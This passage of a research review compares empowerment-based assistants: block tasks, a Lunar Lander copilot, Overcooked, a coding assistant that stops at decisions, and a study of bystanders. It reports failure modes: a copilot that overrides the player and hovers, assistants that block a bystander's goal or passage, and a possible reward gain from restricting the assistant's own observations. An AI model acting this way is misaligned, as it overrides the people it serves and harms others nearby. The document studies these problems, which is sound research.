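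Du and colleagues compared this assistant with one that guesses the goal from the person's moves. They ran 100 trials with the person trapped in a corner by two blocks, and 100 with the person trapped in the centre by four. The table shows how often the person reached the goal within 1,000 steps, and the average number of steps in successful trials.

| Assistant | Corner | Centre |
|---|---|---|
| Guesses among two goals, one of them right | 100%, 4.35 steps | 100%, 2.57 steps |
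| Guesses between two wrong goals | 92%, 4.51 | 55%, 3.3 |
| Guesses among all cells | 90%, 4.35 | 50%, 2.27 |
| Counts the person's outcomes | 100%, 5.24 | 100%, 4.8 |
| Uses the variance of outcomes | 99%, 8.79 | 100%, 6.71 |
| Knows the goal | 100%, 4.1 | 100%, 1.91 |

Guessing the person's goal works best when the assistant has a short list of goals that includes the right one. Otherwise, the assistant sometimes moves a block onto the real goal. The person then stops beside the block, which gives the assistant no further evidence about where they want to go, and neither makes progress. The assistant that counts outcomes avoids this because a block next to the person reduces the count. It takes more steps on average than the guessing assistant because it also opens routes the person doesn't want, but the averages exaggerate the difference because they leave out the trials in which guessing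 failed.

### Lunar Lander

For Lunar Lander, Du and colleagues used the variance of the craft's final positions over 10 random rollouts, which are short simulations with randomly chosen actions. They chose this over counting outcomes because counting was too slow for an assistant that had to learn while people were using it, and because almost every final position is different in a continuous world.

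Variance ranks states differently than a count does. Suppose a pilot can bring the craft to either of two spots 20 metres apart. If both are equally likely, the variance is 100 and the empowerment is 1 bit. If the pilot can also stop at every metre in between, there are 21 possible spots and the empowerment rises to 4.4 bits, but the variance falls to about 37. Gusts of wind that the pilot can't control can also raise the variance. Du and colleagues acknowledge that their measure assumes random disturbances are small and the same everywhere.

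In the game, the player fires thrusters to land a craft between two flags. A copilot sees the craft's motion and the player's last 20 inputs, but not the flags, and can override the player. Du and colleagues trained one copilot on the game's reward alone and another on that reward plus the variance bonus. They first tested both with simulated pilots. The bonus raised the landing rate from 8.5 to 30.7 per cent for a pilot that often chose the wrong action, but made almost no difference for one that tended to repeat its last action (38.4 per cent without the bonus and 37.3 with it).

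Twenty people then played 50 rounds with each copilot, in an order that varied between participants. They landed successfully 33 per cent of the time with the copilot that had the bonus and 17 per cent with the one that did not. The copilot with the bonus slowed the craft and kept it stable without being told to. Participants agreed more strongly that this copilot made parts of the task easier. They also rated their control higher with it, at 4.7 out of 7 compared with 3.6, but this difference was not significant after correcting for the number of questions. Some said they had gained stability but lost some control over the side thrusters.

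The result depended on the weight of the bonus. When the weight was too large, the copilot overrode the player and hovered. This makes sense for an option-value objective, because a craft can still go to many places from the air but not from the ground.

In a simplified version of the problem, hovering earns a bonus of b points at each step, and landing earns 100 points once and ends the game. Hovering forever is worth b/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor, so the copilot lands immediately only if b is below 100(1 − γ). This limit is 1 point per step when γ is 0.99 and 0.1 when γ is 0.999, so making the copilot plan ten times further ahead requires making the bonus ten times smaller.

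The right weight also depends on the units used to measure position. Du and colleagues tried weights from 0.00001 to 10 and chose 0.001. If they had used units a hundred times smaller, a weight of 0.001 would have had the same effect as a weight of 10 in their original units.

### Learned representations and a discounted horizon

*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) replaced random rollouts with neural networks that learn from experience. One network estimates which future states are likely given the person's current action, and another makes the same estimate without that action as an input. The assistant's reward at each step is based on the difference between their outputs, which estimates effective empowerment with a random stopping time.

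Myers and colleagues first made the block-moving task harder by adding more blocks. With two blocks, their assistant eventually did as well as the one from 2020, although it learned more slowly. With more blocks, it did much better than the 2020 assistant, which did worse than one that moved at random.

Another experiment used Overcooked, a game in which two cooks share a kitchen. A neural network trained to imitate human players took the role of the person. The table shows the average score in three kitchens.

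| Kitchen | Effective empowerment | Inferred reward | 2020 method | Random assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Advantages | 72.0 | 60.3 | 36.7 | 59.4 |
| Coordination Ring | 8.4 | 6.0 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
| Cramped Room | 91.3 | 39.2 | 5.1 | 69.3 |

The new method, effective empowerment, scored highest in all three kitchens. A random assistant did surprisingly well, beating the 2020 method in every kitchen and the assistant that inferred a reward in two. Effective empowerment scored 21 to 40 per cent higher than the random assistant, and this margin is a better indication of how much it helped than its lead over the other trained assistants.

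In Coordination Ring, the assistant learned to wait for the cook to put an onion in a pot and then add another to the same pot, even when a second pot was nearly full. Filling the second pot might have produced a soup sooner, but the assistant used the pot the cook had chosen because effective empowerment rewards it for making the cook's own choices matter.

Myers and colleagues tested the planning horizon directly by comparing their usual assistant, which had a discount factor of 0.9, with a greedy one whose factor was 0. The greedy assistant chose whatever gave the person the most influence at the current step, and it did far worse. This supports looking beyond the next step, but it doesn't show how far. Because they tested no other discount factors, the test doesn't show whether performance would fall again at long horizons, or what happens close to 1, where their theorem applies and everyday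 choices lose almost all their weight.

Another test removed the assistant's own action from the networks' inputs. Performance fell, especially with many blocks, probably because the networks were less able to separate the person's influence from the assistant's. The test changed the information available for prediction, but not which outcomes counted as different.

Myers and colleagues name several limits. The assistant must be able to observe the person's actions, and it learns by trial and error while helping. The method also assumes that the person and the assistant share the same state, so an assistant that could restrict its own observations might raise its reward without helping. The experiments used simulated people, and real people may behave differently.

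### Writing only what is predictable

*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025) applied the idea to a coding assistant that suggests how a program might continue. Such assistants often write a long block of code in which one part rests on a wrong guess about what the programmer wants, and the programmer then has to find and fix that part. Ellis and colleagues trained their assistant to write the obvious part and stop where the programmer has a decision to make.

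They prepared the training examples as follows:

1. Take a finished program and cut it at a random point.
2. Ask a language model how probable each continuation in the original program is, given only the text before the cut. The model works in *tokens*, which are words or parts of words, and multiplies their probabilities.
3. Keep the longest continuation whose probability p satisfies −log₂ p < η, where η (eta) is a threshold that the designer chooses.
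4. Train the assistant to write that continuation and then stop.

Suppose the next tokens have probabilities of 0.98, 0.95, 0.9, 0.3, 0.9, 0.9, 0.5 and 0.4. The probability of the whole continuation is their product, which is 0.84 after three tokens and 0.25 after four. With η at 0.32, this probability must stay above about 0.8, so the assistant learns to stop after three tokens. With η at 4, the limit is about 0.06, so it continues for seven tokens, which include a choice the programmer might have made differently.

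The connection with empowerment comes from the information that a person's next token carries about the future text. That information can't exceed the token's entropy, so predictable text carries little of it. If the assistant writes the predictable text, the person's next action is more likely to matter. Ellis and colleagues set the discount factor in effective empowerment to 0, so the calculation covers only the effect of a single action.

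In this method, an option is any token the person might type next. A variable's name can be hard to predict even though it doesn't affect how the program works, so the assistant may stop and leave an unimportant choice to the person. The opposite mistake is more serious. If nearly every programmer leaves a security setting at its default, the assistant will fill it in, even for a programmer who needs to change it. That programmer can still reject or edit the suggestion, but only if they notice.

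Ellis and colleagues first tested their method on 554 programming problems, with a language model playing the programmer. With Gemma 3 as the programmer and a small Llama model as the assistant, the method solved 17.6 per cent of the problems, compared with 7.0 per cent for the best alternative. The abstract reports an average improvement of 192 per cent over an assistant trained on ordinary continuations. This looks too high, because the improvements in the paper's detailed results range from 31 to 191 per cent. A simpler method, which cut off an untrained assistant's suggestions after 10 tokens, sometimes had a higher acceptance rate but led to fewer correct programs.

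In the user study, 18 people each worked on one of two Python problems, first alone and then with each of two assistants in random order. Neither they nor the researcher knew which assistant was which. The baseline assistant was an untrained model whose suggestions stopped after 20 tokens.

| Measure | Trained to stop at decisions | Untrained, up to 20 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Participants who would most enjoy using it | 78% | 22% |
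| Participants who found it more relevant | 61% | 39% |
| Suggestions per person | about 208 | about 333 |
| Average length of a suggestion (characters) | 43.6 | 82.2 |
| Suggestions accepted | 8.08% | 6.18% |
| Characters later deleted per accepted suggestion | 9.56 | 12.91 |

The difference in relevance was not statistically significant. People rejected more than nine out of ten suggestions from either assistant. Because the trained assistant made fewer suggestions, people accepted fewer in total, about 17 per person compared with 21 from the other assistant. Its suggestions were also about half as long, so people may have preferred it partly because it interrupted them less and gave them less text to delete. A comparison with an assistant that made equally short and infrequent suggestions would show whether it mattered where the suggestions stopped.

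The experiments also measured what people liked, accepted and deleted, not whether they solved more problems or understood their programs better. Ellis and colleagues' finding that people preferred the assistant that did less is encouraging, but preference alone can't show whether an assistant preserves options. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of real conversations with AI assistants, found that users gave higher ratings to interactions with more potential to disempower them.

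The simulated tests used a threshold of η = 0.32, and the user study used η = 4, which the researchers chose after a pilot study. The suitable threshold may therefore depend on who is using the assistant, and the designer still has to set how much the assistant writes before returning control.

Coding agents now attempt tasks that would take a skilled programmer hours, with thousands of actions between human decisions. If each of the agent's actions were 99 per cent predictable, Ellis and colleagues' rule would make it stop after 22 actions at η = 0.32 and after 275 at η = 4. A designer could raise η further, but the agent would then make more of the real decisions. The method is also based only on the person's next action, so it can't be used to separate choices that are easy to change from choices that limit the whole project. Whether to call a variable "total" or "sum" may be as unpredictable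 as which database to use, but changing the database after three hours could mean rewriting most of the program.

### When someone else is in the room

All of these assistants count the options of one person. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) adds a bystander whom the assistant is not trying to help. In the simulation, the user and the bystander walk to goals on a five-by-five grid with walls and boxes. Each time one of them reaches a goal, a new goal appears elsewhere.

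The assistant's reward is the user's empowerment over a horizon of three steps, computed from features that record only the user's position on the grid. The score is estimated by trying each possible first move, simulating random moves for the other two steps, and measuring how much the first move reveals about the final position. Yang and colleagues define the score as effective empowerment, but because the simulated moves are random, it doesn't depend on what the user would actually do. The random moves also give less weight to outcomes that take several deliberate steps to reach. If a person has five possible moves and a door is three steps straight ahead, the chance of reaching it after a correct first step is only 1 in 25.

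At each step, the assistant measures the user's influence only by where the user could be three steps later, but its planning horizon is much longer. With a discount factor of 0.99, the effective horizon is 100 steps, twice the length of an episode, so the assistant plans for the user's influence throughout the episode.

The researchers generated 100 layouts for each of four sets of abilities. They compared the assistant with one that tries to help the user reach a particular goal. The table shows the share of layouts in which the bystander had less empowerment over the episode than with an assistant that acted at random.

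| What the assistant can do | Maximises the user's empowerment | Pursues the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box from anywhere | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander for three steps | 27% | 96% |

A more capable empowerment assistant was not always worse for the bystander. Yang and colleagues suggest that an assistant that can move any box has more ways to help the user without getting in the bystander's way. They attribute the difference in the last row to how each assistant treats the bystander's movements. The goal-directed assistant treats them as interference and freezes the bystander, whereas the empowerment score already assumes that the bystander moves at random.

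Under the paper's definition, any loss counts, however small, so an assistant with no systematic effect on the bystander might show a loss in about half of the layouts. Rates such as 43 or 56 per cent are therefore weak evidence by themselves. The differences between the two objectives are stronger evidence, and they were statistically significant in the last two rows.

The comparison with a random assistant also raises the baseline problem that affects side-effect penalties. In one layout, the bystander starts trapped in a corner by a box. A random assistant sometimes frees them by accident, while the trained one leaves the box in place because moving it wouldn't help the user. This counts as disempowerment, but it would not if the baseline were an assistant that did nothing.

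The harm was clearer in other layouts. An assistant that could only push boxes moved them towards the bystander's goal and then stood on the goal for the rest of the episode. Another assistant arranged boxes into a narrow passage and blocked it with its body.

Yang and colleagues then trained an assistant to maximise the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. They used 110 new layouts in which people had to pick up a key before they could enter their goal. The assistant that considered only the user had reduced the bystander's empowerment in 106 of them. In 52 per cent of those 106, the new objective gave the bystander more empowerment than the user-only objective had, and in the rest it made no significant difference. The new objective also reduced the user's reward.

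An assistant that maximises an unweighted sum of people's scores can still sacrifice one person's options for another's. Suppose a person and a housemate share the kitchen, and each has 8 outcomes to choose from, or 3 bits. A plan that gives the person 16 outcomes and the housemate only 1 raises the person's score by 1 bit but lowers the sum from 6 bits to 4. If the plan instead gives the person 128 outcomes, the sum rises to 7 bits, so the assistant carries it out and leaves the housemate with no choice. The extra weight that Heitzig and Potham give to people with little power can prevent this. In a simple version, the assistant minimises the sum of 1/outcomes over both people. The 128-outcome plan would raise this sum from 0.25 to about 1.01, so the assistant would reject it.

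### How the studies compare

| Study | Horizon | Features | Who received help | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Du and colleagues, blocks | Sampled sequences of moves | Positions of the person and blocks | Simulated person | 100% reached the goal; 50 to 100% when the assistant guessed it |
| Du and colleagues, Lunar Lander | 10 random rollouts | Final position of the craft | 20 people | 33% landed; 17% without the bonus |
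| Myers and colleagues | Random stopping time; usual discount factor of 0.9 | Learned from the whole state | Simulated people | Overcooked scores 21 to 40% above a random assistant |
| Ellis and colleagues | The person's next action | All of the text | Simulated programmers and 18 people | 78% preferred it |
| Yang and colleagues | Three-step count; discount factor of 0.99 | The user's position | Simulated user, with a bystander | Bystander lost options in 27 to 56% of the main layouts |

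The studies differ in tasks, measures and training methods as well as horizons and features, so the table can't show which horizon or set of features works best. Searches for experiments from 2026 found none that trained an assistant on a person's options and varied only the counting horizon or the features. The experiment that restricted a four-legged robot's features to the position of a ball comes close, but that robot was increasing its own options. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues compare measures of a simulated person's options in random environments, but they don't train an assistant to maximise them.

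The greedy assistant in Myers and colleagues' study is the clearest controlled test of a horizon, but it covers only two settings of the planning discount. None of the four studies tests whether a patient assistant would stockpile, because their tasks, which involve blocks, thrusters, onions and lines of code, include no savings that an assistant could withhold now to offer a person more choice later.
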